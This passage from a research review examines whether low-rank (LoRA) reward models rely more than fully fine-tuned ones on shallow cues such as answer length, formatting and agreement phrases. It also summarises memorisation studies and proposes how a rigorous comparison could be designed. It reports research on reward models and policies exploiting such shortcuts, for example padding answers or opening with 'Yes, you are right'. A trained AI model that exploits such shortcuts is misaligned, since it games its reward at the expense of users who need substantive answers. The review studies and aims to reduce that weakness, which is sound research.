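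*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) suggests that LoRA suits stylistic preferences better than accuracy because it does not learn facts consistently. The paper describes chat models fine-tuned on separate categories of preference, such as conciseness and accuracy. Training on conciseness shortened answers by 60%, but only about 40% of these categories improved significantly.

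The paper offers this explanation but does not test it against full fine-tuning. Two other possible causes it mentions are the small number of examples for some preferences and the use of the same training settings throughout. Even if LoRA is poor at adding new facts to a chat model, a LoRA reward model might still recognise correct answers using facts already stored in its backbone.

### What equal accuracy can hide

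In the earlier example, a reward model that always picks the longer answer and one that judges substance both get 70 of 100 pairs right. If the second model is equally accurate whichever answer is longer, splitting the pairs by length separates them:

| Reward model | Longer answer is better (70 pairs) | Shorter answer is better (30 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |
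| Judges substance | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Higher accuracy narrows the range of how much a reward model could rely on length, but doesn't settle it. A model that is right on 79% of these pairs could be right on about 79% of each group, or on all 70 pairs where the longer answer is better and only nine of the other 30. Sidahmed and colleagues' best result on Reddit summaries was about 79%, and they did not break their results down by length. If length predicted preferences as well there as in this example, their models could have relied on it to very different degrees and still produced the same results.

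Blair and colleagues wrote test examples in which one statement repeats most of a person's wording but reverses the opinion ("It should be legal" becomes "It should be illegal"), while another keeps the opinion and changes the wording. A model that follows wording will choose the wrong statement. The researchers then compared training the embedding model on examples like these with training it on examples where the matching opinion also had similar wording.

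The two models' scores differed by less than two points on real votes (68.6% and 67.0%) but by more than 20 points on the test examples with reversed opinions (80.0% and 59.3%). Ordinary accuracy therefore did not reveal how much the models differed in resistance to misleading wording. They also differed in rank (16 and 64), learning rate and number of training examples, so we can't infer the effect of rank from this result.

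Another experiment in the same paper gives a small reason to doubt that restricting a model makes it shallower. Blair and colleagues froze the embedding model and trained a linear map of rank 20 on people's votes about each topic. It scored 77.6% on other people's votes and 81.1% on the examples with reversed opinions, even though the votes were not selected to separate opinion from wording. Replacing the linear map with a more flexible neural network lowered these scores to 73.5% and 66.5%, so the restricted model was more accurate and depended less on wording. But the restriction here is on a map applied to fixed embeddings, which is closer to a reward model's head than to an adapter.

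Reward models of the same rank can also perform differently. *Regularizing Hidden States* proposes giving the reward model a second output trained to keep predicting the text of the chosen answers. With 400,000 training pairs, this raised accuracy only from 72.1% to 73.2% on the same-source test, but from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment. Comparisons of ranks should therefore include data on which the shortcuts learned in training fail.

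### A difference that disappeared with tuning

Apparent differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning can come from the learning rate. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, using classifiers that decide whether a user's prompt is safe. They used an encoder with about 400 million weights and, for LoRA, put rank-16 adapters on all its linear layers. They ran each method 15 times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of new weights.

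The criterion for equivalence, set before the experiment, was that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy between low-rank and fully fine-tuned reward models had to lie within two points of zero. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference.

They first used conventional learning rates, with the rate for LoRA ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. Then they searched six rates for each method on separate validation data and repeated the test:

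| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 82.57% | 84.63% | 2.06 points | 1.17 to 2.95 |
| Chosen by search | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 points | −0.75 to 0.00 |

At the conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored higher, but the interval extended beyond the two-point margin, so the test was inconclusive. After the learning-rate search, the two methods were equivalent. The best rate for both was a quarter of the conventional one. On the validation data, using the conventional rate instead lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by 0.2. A researcher who tested only the conventional rates could have mistaken an effect of the learning rate for an effect of low rank.

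Alderete and colleagues also took the models trained at conventional rates and tested them on harmless prompts that look harmful. A classifier that flags such prompts is probably reacting to alarming words instead of what the user wants, so this test is close to measuring how much a model relies on a shallow feature. The experiment included a decoder with three kinds of output. A decoder reads text from left to right, as a chat model does.

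| Model and output | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, full | Harmless prompts flagged, LoRA | Harmless prompts flagged, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | 82.6% | 84.6% | 37.9% | 27.1% |
| Decoder, classification head | 78.0% | 80.8% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Decoder, written verdict | 78.7% | 81.3% | 66.0% | 45.7% |
| Decoder, written verdict and reason | 82.7% | 82.6% | 29.1% | 34.2% |

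LoRA looks shallower in the first three rows, but it was also less accurate. In the last row, where accuracy was equal, LoRA flagged fewer harmless prompts than full fine-tuning did. It also caught fewer of the toxic prompts (88.4% against 93.0%), so it may have been more biased toward labeling prompts safe. Still, the difference reversed when accuracy was equal, so a test of reward models would need to allow for the possibility that lower accuracy makes LoRA look shallower.

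The learning rate can also distort comparisons between ranks. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems, using the same recipe at every rank and one random seed. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. Higher rank can't have made the problems that much harder to learn, and the paper concludes that the combination of rank, batch size and optimisation settings made training unstable.

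Sidahmed and colleagues searched for suitable learning rates, which makes their comparison more credible than most. But on Reddit comments, the best rate for rank 16 on the largest backbone was the lowest they tried, so a lower rate might have worked better.

### What a direct test needs

A direct test would be to train reward models from one backbone on the same preference pairs, with full fine-tuning and, separately, with adapters of several ranks (say 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256). A frozen backbone with a trained head would be a useful lower limit. The adapters should cover all the linear layers. If they covered only the attention layers, a difference from full fine-tuning could come from the untouched MLP layers instead of the rank.

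Each rank needs its own learning-rate search, with as many attempts as full fine-tuning gets. The rate should be chosen by accuracy on validation pairs, not by the model's reliance on length. This matters because Feng and colleagues, studying subliminal learning, found the strongest effects of low rank when they chose rates that maximised the effect itself. The scale factor α/r also needs a consistent rule across ranks, because it changes the size of the updates.

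Even well-tuned models may end up with different accuracies. Drake and Eberstadt had this problem when comparing ranks on insecure code. All their rank-64 adapters reached a lower training loss than any rank-1 adapter, so they attribute the difference in misalignment partly to how much the models had learned. For reward models, one solution is to save each model at several points during training and measure accuracy and reliance at each point. If the rank-4 model preferred padded answers more often than the fully fine-tuned one whenever the two were equally accurate, that would support the claim that low rank makes reward models shallower.

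Studies should measure reliance on shallow features with counterfactual pairs, like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes two tests that are useful together. In the first, a reward model compares two rewrites of an answer that have the same content but different lengths. In the second, it compares the shorter rewrite with an off-topic one that may be longer or more polished. A model that ignores length should have no consistent preference in the first test and choose the relevant answer in the second. The second test is needed because a model that scored answers at random would also pass the first.

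Comparing score changes across models can be misleading when some models spread their scores more widely than others. Suppose padding an answer raises its score by 0.4 in two models. If good and bad answers typically differ by 2 points in one model and by 0.5 in the other, padding matters much more in the second. Researchers should divide the change by the model's typical score difference, or count how often the padded answer scores higher than the original.

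The test should measure other biases as well as length bias. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reducing one bias can push a reward model toward others that also correlate with preference, and sycophancy and expressed confidence are the most likely to replace length. A lower rank might have the same effect, making a model less sensitive to length but more sensitive to confidence. The test should also include prompts for which a long answer is better, because two corrections for length bias that *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews more than doubled the error rate on such prompts.

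### How many pairs and training runs

Suppose a fully fine-tuned reward model prefers the padded version in 60% of counterfactual pairs, and we want to detect a difference of three points in a low-rank model. For two independent sets of pairs, the number needed in each set is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d².

Here p is the approximate share for both models, and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of detecting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.03, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.24 / 0.0009, or about 4,200 pairs for each model.

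Scoring the same pairs with both models is more efficient because only the pairs on which they disagree reveal a difference. If the models disagreed on 20% of pairs, about 1,700 pairs in total would be enough. *Robust Reward Modeling* used 300 preference pairs for its rewriting tests. At the same rate of disagreement, a comparison using 300 pairs could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

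More pairs can't compensate for too few training runs. The standard deviation between seeds for Alderete and colleagues' LoRA models was 2.0 points at the conventional learning rate and 0.65 points at the better one. If reliance on length also had a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs of each method, a comparison with one run per method could reliably detect only differences of about eight points or more. Five runs per method would lower that threshold to 3.5 points, and 15 would lower it to about two. With a standard deviation of 0.65 points, five runs per method would be enough to detect a difference of 1.2 points.

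Such a test is feasible. *Regularizing Hidden States* reports that training a two-billion-weight reward model with LoRA on 40,000 pairs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Five runs at each of five ranks would take about 760 hours, plus the time for full fine-tuning and the learning-rate searches.

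## What does a low-rank reward model learn from human preferences?

Verhoeven and colleagues studied in detail what LoRA reward models learn from preference data. Their models memorised most of the pairs they trained on. On new pairs, they tended to give higher scores to answers that were long or that did what the user asked. All the main models had rank 32, so the study can't show whether another rank or full fine-tuning would have changed these results.

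### Measuring memorisation

A reward model can rank a training pair correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it remembers that particular pair. To separate the two, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They calculated the average probability that the models gave to the user's choice, first for the 20 models that had trained on the pair and then for the five that had not. The first average minus the second is the pair's counterfactual memorisation. Three invented pairs show how it works:

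| Pair | Trained on it | Not trained on it | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short answer beat a long one | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| A relevant answer beat an irrelevant one | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| One of two similar answers won | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The models had to memorise the first pair, since models that don't train on it favour the wrong answer. The other two pairs have the same low value for different reasons. A general rule already covers the second, while the models fail to learn the third even when they train on it. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore analysed all three quantities. Below, the training probability is the average for models that trained on the pair, and the held-out probability is the average for the rest.

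They held out whole users instead of single pairs, so that a model could not learn a user's tastes from that person's other conversations. The pairs came from two datasets:

- **PRISM** has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users in 38 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, users rated up to four answers, drawn from 21 language models, on a scale from 1 to 100.
- **Community Alignment** has 137,000 pairs in the English subset used here, from about 770 users in India and the United States. Users picked the best of four answers, all written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

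Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B using adapters on all its projection matrices. The adapters made up about 2% of the weights. They trained for three passes over the pairs. Validation accuracy was highest after the first pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% by the end. They deliberately continued past the first pass to study memorisation, so a developer who stopped there would probably get a model that had memorised less.

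### Which features matter

To find out what kinds of pairs the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues used language-processing tools, classifiers and a language model to annotate every answer with 84 features. These covered length and complexity (9 features), dialogue acts such as apologising or giving an opinion (23), emotion (28), politeness (4), behaviours such as complying or refusing (16), sycophancy (3) and how far the answer presents its author as human (1). For each pair, they used the difference in these features between the chosen and rejected answers. They added information from the datasets, such as which model wrote each answer.

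They then trained a small neural network to predict a pair's training probability, held-out probability or counterfactual memorisation from these differences. A method called SHAP splits each prediction into a baseline plus a contribution from each feature. For example, a predicted held-out probability of 0.73 might be a baseline of 0.70, plus 0.08 because the chosen answer was longer, minus 0.05 because it contained a disclaimer.

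The table below gives the average size of the contributions from several groups of features. Only their relative sizes matter here.

| Feature group | PRISM, training | PRISM, held-out | Community, training | Community, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
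| Complying, refusing and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Information about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The network explained 56% of the variation in training probability for PRISM and 63% for Community Alignment. It explained 52% and 38% for held-out probability, and 39% and 33% for counterfactual memorisation. Much of the variation in memorisation therefore comes from something these features do not capture, or from noise.

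### Memorising the easy pairs

In PRISM, the gap between a user's two ratings measures how strongly the user preferred the chosen answer. As this gap grew, the probability that the models gave the chosen answer rose steadily on training pairs but hardly changed on held-out pairs, except at the extremes.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that a good reward model would handle obvious pairs with general rules and memorise only subtle or controversial ones. They suspect the Bradley-Terry loss is the cause, because a model can lower it by widening the score gap on pairs it already ranks correctly.

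But the result has other possible explanations. For PRISM, the researchers used a version of the loss from Meta's Llama 2 that requires a larger score difference, by up to one point, when the gap in ratings is larger. With the full one-point margin, a pair that would otherwise end at a difference of 0.8 (a probability of 0.69) would need a difference of 1.8 (a probability of 0.86) to reach the same loss. (The formula printed in the paper adds this margin instead of subtracting it, which would have the opposite effect, but Llama 2's loss subtracts it.) The loss therefore partly explains the higher confidence on strongly preferred training pairs.

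The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such margin. But in that dataset the researchers had to estimate the strength of a preference from how much users agreed about the same answers. If six of ten users prefer one answer and four prefer the other, no reward model can give all ten choices a high probability, because its input doesn't identify the user. The training probability would therefore rise with agreement under any training method.

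### Learning how the dataset was made

In PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have picked up differences in the text. Their average scores for the 21 language models closely matched the users' ratings, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. When an answer from a usually popular model lost, the probability that the reward models gave to the user's choice fell sharply if the comparison was held out of training, and less if it was included. The reward models had apparently learned to favour certain language models' answers and then memorised the exceptions.

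This preference is not entirely shallow, because some of the 21 models write better answers. The regression can't separate their style from their quality. Still, a reward model that detects a good model's style would also score that model's mistakes highly.

In Community Alignment, the held-out probability was much lower for users with no education beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in their English or choice of topics. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and the paper concludes that the reward models memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences.

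That conclusion seems too strong. Each subset left out only about a fifth of the users, so most of this group was still in the training data. If the reward models had learned to recognise the group and its tastes, they should have predicted its held-out members well, but they predicted those members worse. They more likely memorised individual pairs from users whose choices were harder to predict.

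### Length, compliance and sycophancy

Length and complexity affected held-out pairs about twice as much as training pairs. In PRISM, the held-out probability was higher when the chosen answer was longer or more complex, and memorisation was higher when that answer was shorter or simpler. The reward models seem to apply a rule like "longer is better" to new pairs and memorise the training pairs that break it.

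A second analysis supports this. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that extracts a small set of recurring features, on differences between the backbone's representations of the two answers in each pair. GPT-5 then described each feature in words. In PRISM, pairs that the models predicted well only after training on them tended to have very brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word. Pairs they predicted well with or without training on them tended to have long, neutral answers that did what the user asked.

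The evidence from Community Alignment is weaker. In PRISM, the difference in the number of distinct words correlated at −0.95 with its contribution to memorisation, but in Community Alignment the correlation was only 0.07. The autoencoder also found few clear differences there, perhaps because one model wrote all the answers.

Similarly, in PRISM, the reward models predicted a user's choice more easily when only the chosen answer complied with the request, and less easily when only the chosen answer refused. Disclaimers and comments about being an AI, which often accompany refusals, increased memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models generalise to compliant answers but must memorise cases in which users preferred a refusal. Refusals were too rare in Community Alignment to test this.

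These results do not prove that the models relied too heavily on length or compliance. If longer answers are usually better, even an ideal reward model with imperfect information about quality will use length as evidence and misjudge some exceptions. The study did not use counterfactual pairs, which could show how much scores rise when only length changes. Verhoeven and colleagues also describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

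The three sycophancy features contributed little overall, except for accepting the user's framing of a question without challenge. When only the chosen answer did this, the held-out probability fell and memorisation rose in both datasets. The models underestimated how often users would choose such answers, whereas we would expect a sycophantic reward model to overestimate it. In PRISM, however, the held-out probability rose slightly when only the chosen answer validated the user.

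### A larger backbone

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, using ten subsets instead of 25. Results for individual pairs correlated strongly between the two backbones, and the same groups of features best predicted memorisation. The larger model memorised slightly more but predicted held-out pairs only a little better. This makes it less likely that the findings are specific to the one-billion-parameter model, but many current reward models are larger than either.

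The held-out probabilities are also noisy because each is an average over only five models, or two with the larger backbone. If a pair's probability had a standard deviation of 0.2 across models, an average over five would have a standard error of about 0.09, enough to hide a small amount of memorisation in a single pair. Averages over thousands of pairs are more reliable.

### Does LoRA memorise less?

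The adapters had enough capacity to store their labels, as expected from the bit count. Most pairs had high training probabilities, and the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass over the same pairs. This fits *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), which measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits of storage per trained weight in adapters on a very small language model. A very low rank might still limit storage on a much larger dataset, since *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that lower-rank adapters reach their limit with fewer stored items.

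Verhoeven and colleagues expect their findings to hold for full fine-tuning, though they did not test this. They say LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning at the same performance, and call the consensus on this "relatively unanimous". They therefore reason that a fully fine-tuned model could memorise whatever their adapters did.

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) provide the best support in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. They hid real medical records in training data for medical questions, then gave the trained model the start of a record and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens. LoRA reduced this copying by up to a factor of ten, with similar accuracy on medical questions. They tuned the learning rate for each model and tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The main experiments used federated learning, in which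 several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, but LoRA also reduced copying in ordinary training.

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers. When each text appeared 20 times in the data, more than half of the fully fine-tuned model's outputs paraphrased training text, compared with almost none from the model with rank-16 adapters. Varying the rank between 4 and 32 had little effect on how closely the outputs resembled the training texts.

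Other results are less consistent. In *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's loss could distinguish training texts from unseen ones. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a one-billion-weight Llama model, full fine-tuning scored 0.9999 and LoRA scored 0.49. With a seven-billion-weight model, LoRA's score rose to 0.79. Both methods used the same learning rate, so the one-billion-weight model may have learned very little with LoRA.

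Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, used an older kind of adapter that adds small layers to the network. At similar performance, their test identified 15% to 17% of the training texts with adapters, 19% with full fine-tuning and 82% when they trained only the output layer. Training fewer weights therefore doesn't always reduce memorisation. In a second test, on all three datasets, a secret number in the training data was easier for an attacker to recover with the larger of the two adapters than with full fine-tuning.

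All four studies measured memory for text, which takes far more storage than preference labels. LoRA could therefore memorise much less text than full fine-tuning and still memorise about as many labels.

### Would less memorisation mean more reliance on length?

If LoRA memorises fewer preference labels, and a reward model has to memorise the exceptions to a length rule, LoRA could leave more of that rule in place. No one has tested this inference, and LoRA could instead weaken the rule.

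If the longer answer wins in 70 of 100 training pairs, a model that can detect only length minimises its loss by giving the longer answer a score advantage of ln(70/30), or 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. If another model also memorises 20 of the 30 exceptions, those pairs no longer limit the length advantage, and the best value for the remaining 80 pairs is ln(70/10), or 1.95. The second model therefore relies more on length, giving the longer answer in a new pair an 88% chance of winning.

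A model that memorises less might instead have to find a better rule to explain the exceptions, if its backbone can support one.

The closest evidence comes from text classifiers. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* tracked the training loss on sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. With LoRA, the loss fell on most examples where people agreed but rose on those where people strongly disagreed. With full fine-tuning, it fell on both. The paper attributes the difference to LoRA's limited rank, which would support the idea that adapters learn the common pattern and neglect the exceptions.

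But the experiment used one learning rate for every method, and the LoRA models were less accurate. They may have been at an earlier stage of training, when a model has learned the general pattern but not yet memorised the exceptions. In a Qwen model with three billion weights, the loss on disputed examples rose by 0.13 at rank 16 and by only 0.10 at rank 4. If limited rank had caused the rise, it should have been larger at rank 4. Exceptions to a shortcut also need not be disputed. For example, people can agree completely that a short answer is better, even when a shortcut that favours length would pick the longer one.

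## What else makes reward models shallow?

A reward model can come to rely on shallow features because of its preference data, its annotators' tastes, its training loss or its backbone, with or without a low-rank adapter. Researchers have also reduced this reliance by changing the data or the loss without changing the rank.

### Longer answers win slightly more often

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. The chosen answer is longer in 58% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would be right 58% of the time. That is a weaker shortcut than the 70% in the earlier examples, but ordinary reward models still leaned heavily on it. The table gives their accuracy before and after a correction for length:

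| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

The last column is an estimate from the other figures. A model picks the longer answer when it agrees with people who chose the longer one or disagrees with people who chose the shorter one. The ordinary Gemma model picked the longer answer in about 69% of pairs, while people picked it in 58%. Some exaggeration is normal, because a reward model picks whichever answer scores higher, however small the difference. A model that had learned only that longer answers win 58% of the time would pick the longer one every time.

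The correction has three stages. The reward model first trains normally for 480 of the run's 938 steps. A second network with only 6,400 weights then learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. In the last stage, the reward model trains on

L = L_BT + |ρ(r, r̂)|,

where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss, r̂ is the score predicted from length, and ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores in a batch. The two networks take turns to train, eight steps at a time, so the small one can keep track of any length bias that remains.

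This cut the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair from 23.8 points to 7.9 for Qwen and from 33.2 to 2.7 for Gemma. Overall accuracy changed by less than a point, so the models could perform about as well while relying less on length. The training description mentions no adapters, which suggests full fine-tuning. If so, the ordinary models developed their length bias without any limit on rank.

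Qwen's scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. Even so, a linear predictor worked nearly as well as the small network when the reward model chose the best of eight answers.

### Did the annotators like length for its own sake?

The longer answers may have won 58% of the time because they were better or because annotators favor length itself. If favoring length had been the main reason, a reward model that stopped using length should have become clearly worse at predicting choices, but its accuracy did not clearly drop.

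Less reassuringly, Qwen's Bradley-Terry loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566 during the last stage, so length had carried some information about the annotators' choices. Knowing only which answer is longer could lower the average loss by much less, from 0.693 to 0.680. The correction must therefore have removed something else, perhaps information about how much longer an answer is, or some of the substance that tends to come with length.

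A better way to isolate taste is to show people two versions of an answer that differ only in length, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do with a sample of their counterfactual pairs. A reward model that reproduces the annotators' taste models them accurately, and a higher rank would not make it less biased. Some datasets use language models as annotators instead. Hong, Lee and colleagues warn in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) that these models often favour wordy answers and answers they wrote themselves.

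### Agreement as a planted shortcut

Agreement is harder to count than length, because agreeing with a user who is right is correct. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoided this problem by setting the correlation between agreement and preference themselves. They used questions in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure, and added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained reward models with rank-64 adapters on Llama-3 8B.

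To weaken the shortcut, they grouped answers by whether the phrase appeared and penalised differences between the groups' scores. They measured these differences with the maximum mean discrepancy. It is calculated by choosing, from a family of functions of the score, the one whose average differs most between the groups, and squaring that difference. For a feature with many values, such as length, they divided the answers into 10 to 30 groups and added up the penalties for every pair of groups.

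One version of the penalty compares all answers that contain the phrase with all those that don't. It would penalise even a perfect reward model, because 80% of the answers with the phrase are chosen answers, which should score higher. The other version avoids this problem by comparing chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected ones.

Wang and colleagues trained a chat model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the first version of the penalty and to 19.8% with the second.

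The drop from 92.7% to 19.8% may sound larger than it is. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, that chance would only have to fall from 99.8% to 96.8% to produce this drop. The user's suggested answer was always correct, so the phrase was true. The experiment tests whether a reward model learns to favour a stock phrase, which is easier to detect than agreement with a false belief.

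A second experiment used reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular topic, such as food. The better version of the penalty reduced the resulting bias for all nine topics tested. It also made the chat model much more accurate on restaurant reviews, but less accurate on film reviews. When the topic was comedy, accuracy on reviews that mentioned it fell from 75.8% to 56.4%. The bias on film reviews could have shrunk partly because the model had learned less, a problem that also makes comparisons between ranks hard to interpret.

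All these reward models had the same rank, so changing the loss was enough to change the behaviour they produced. But equal score distributions do not guarantee that a model ignores a feature. It could add points for length on half of the prompts and subtract them on the other half, and the overall distributions might still match.

### Scores that keep spreading apart

The Bradley-Terry loss can itself encourage overconfidence, because it always falls a little further when the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Hong and colleagues trace where this growth happens. They write the score as

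r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where w is the head's list of weights, h is the last hidden state and ψ is the angle between them. In their experiments ‖w‖ stayed close to its starting value of 1. The differences between scores therefore had to grow through the hidden states, whose lengths spread out during training. They argue that this spread makes reward models fit their training data too closely.

Their remedy adds the squared average score of all the answers in a batch to the loss, multiplied by a constant λ. They tested it on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in each hard pair has the more attractive style:

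| λ | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 70.0% |

Skywork AI had already released the reward model in the first row, so other differences in training could affect the comparison with it. The remaining rows are more informative because the researchers trained those models themselves. As λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, overall accuracy stayed at about 70%, but the drop from easy to hard pairs shrank from 39.5 points to 26.2, so these models relied on style to different degrees.

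The reason the penalty works is less clear. It is a squared average, so its gradient is the same for every answer in the batch, and a batch with scores of 10 and −10 has no penalty at all. This conflicts with Hong and colleagues' claim that the penalty pushes back hardest on answers with extreme scores. The penalty directly removes only a constant added to every score, which the Bradley-Terry loss ignores. The spread of the hidden states did shrink, but the explanation for this is incomplete.

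Separate evidence suggests that the loss matters. Smaller experiments used labels from another reward model. Models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss agreed more with those labels than models trained with a loss that pushes scores apart even more strongly, for all four backbones on all four test sets. However, these experiments did not measure how much the models relied on particular shallow features.

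The paper mentions no adapters, and its learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter model also suggests full fine-tuning. The "effective rank" it reports measures how many directions the hidden states occupy and is unrelated to adapter rank.

With the penalty at λ = 0.001, a chat model trained on the reward model's scores wrote answers 39% shorter than one trained on the scores of Skywork's model. Its length-adjusted win rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 9.0%.

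### A backbone that cannot see substance clearly

More preference data will not always remove a shortcut. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier theory by Moya and others for a model whose score is a weighted sum of features. In that theory, the model can come to rely on a shallow feature because chosen answers have more of it on average, or because it correlates with substance and so shares its predictive value. Both are properties of the data's distribution, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution does not change them.

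Bombari and Mondelli's unpenalised regression stopped relying on the spurious feature once it had enough data, but the core feature was directly available to it. A reward model may have only imperfect information about a response's substance.

For example, suppose substance and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and a linear model must predict substance from length and a noisy reading of substance. These are the best weights with unlimited data:

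| Variance of the noise | Weight on the reading of substance | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

If a reward model's backbone judges correctness poorly, length can help the model predict what its noisy estimate of correctness misses. This would be true under any training method. Relying on length would make the model's predictions better on average but worse on padded answers.

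Comparisons of backbones fit this explanation. The ordinary Gemma and Qwen models in the length experiment trained on the same pairs, yet Gemma's accuracy gap was almost ten points wider. The three audited Skywork models also shared their training data but differed widely in how much they relied on style. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a backbone's ability to judge substance, because backbones can also start with different biases toward particular styles.

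Low-rank fine-tuning could strengthen this cause if full fine-tuning would have taught the backbone to judge substance better. The model's estimate of substance would then be noisier than under full fine-tuning, and length would remain a useful cue. If the backbone already judges substance well, or if neither method can improve its judgment, low rank has no effect in this way.

### Giving fragile pairs less weight

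A reward model may rank a pair correctly only because the chosen answer has attractive formatting. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such pairs during training and reduces their influence. It uses fixed rules to create altered versions of each chosen answer. These rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition or make the tone more neutral. For mathematics and code, the rules must preserve every number.

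The current reward model then scores each version. A pair's sensitivity s is the average change in its score difference, plus an extra amount for versions that now lose to the rejected answer. The weight of the pair in the loss is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the chosen answer leads by 0.8, and removing its bullet points reduces the lead to 0.3. If this is the only altered version, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual. If the altered answer instead fell behind by 0.2, s would be 1.0 and the pair would get the minimum weight of 0.1.

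Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench:

| Backbone and adapter | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rank 16 | Ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 50.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, rank 16 | Reweighted | 91.1% | 50.0% | 41.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B, rank 96 | Ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 40.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, rank 96 | Reweighted | 90.4% | 54.4% | 36.0 points |

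The ordinary model with the higher rank did better on hard pairs, but it also had a larger backbone and accepted longer inputs, so we can't attribute any of the 8.5-point difference to rank. Within each backbone, the drop shrank even though the rank stayed the same.

Reweighting the data with sensitivities computed only once, before training, lowered accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%, below the ordinary model's 41.3%. At that point a reward model has not yet learned which features to rely on, so the sensitivities can single out the wrong pairs. This result also makes it unlikely that just any reweighting would have helped.

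The improved four-billion-weight model shows that a rank-16 adapter can rely less on style and rank more hard pairs correctly, so at least part of the ordinary model's weakness did not come from a limit on what the adapter could express. The correction's success doesn't prove what caused the weakness, since it might equally reduce a style bias caused by low rank.

### Changing how common the shortcut is

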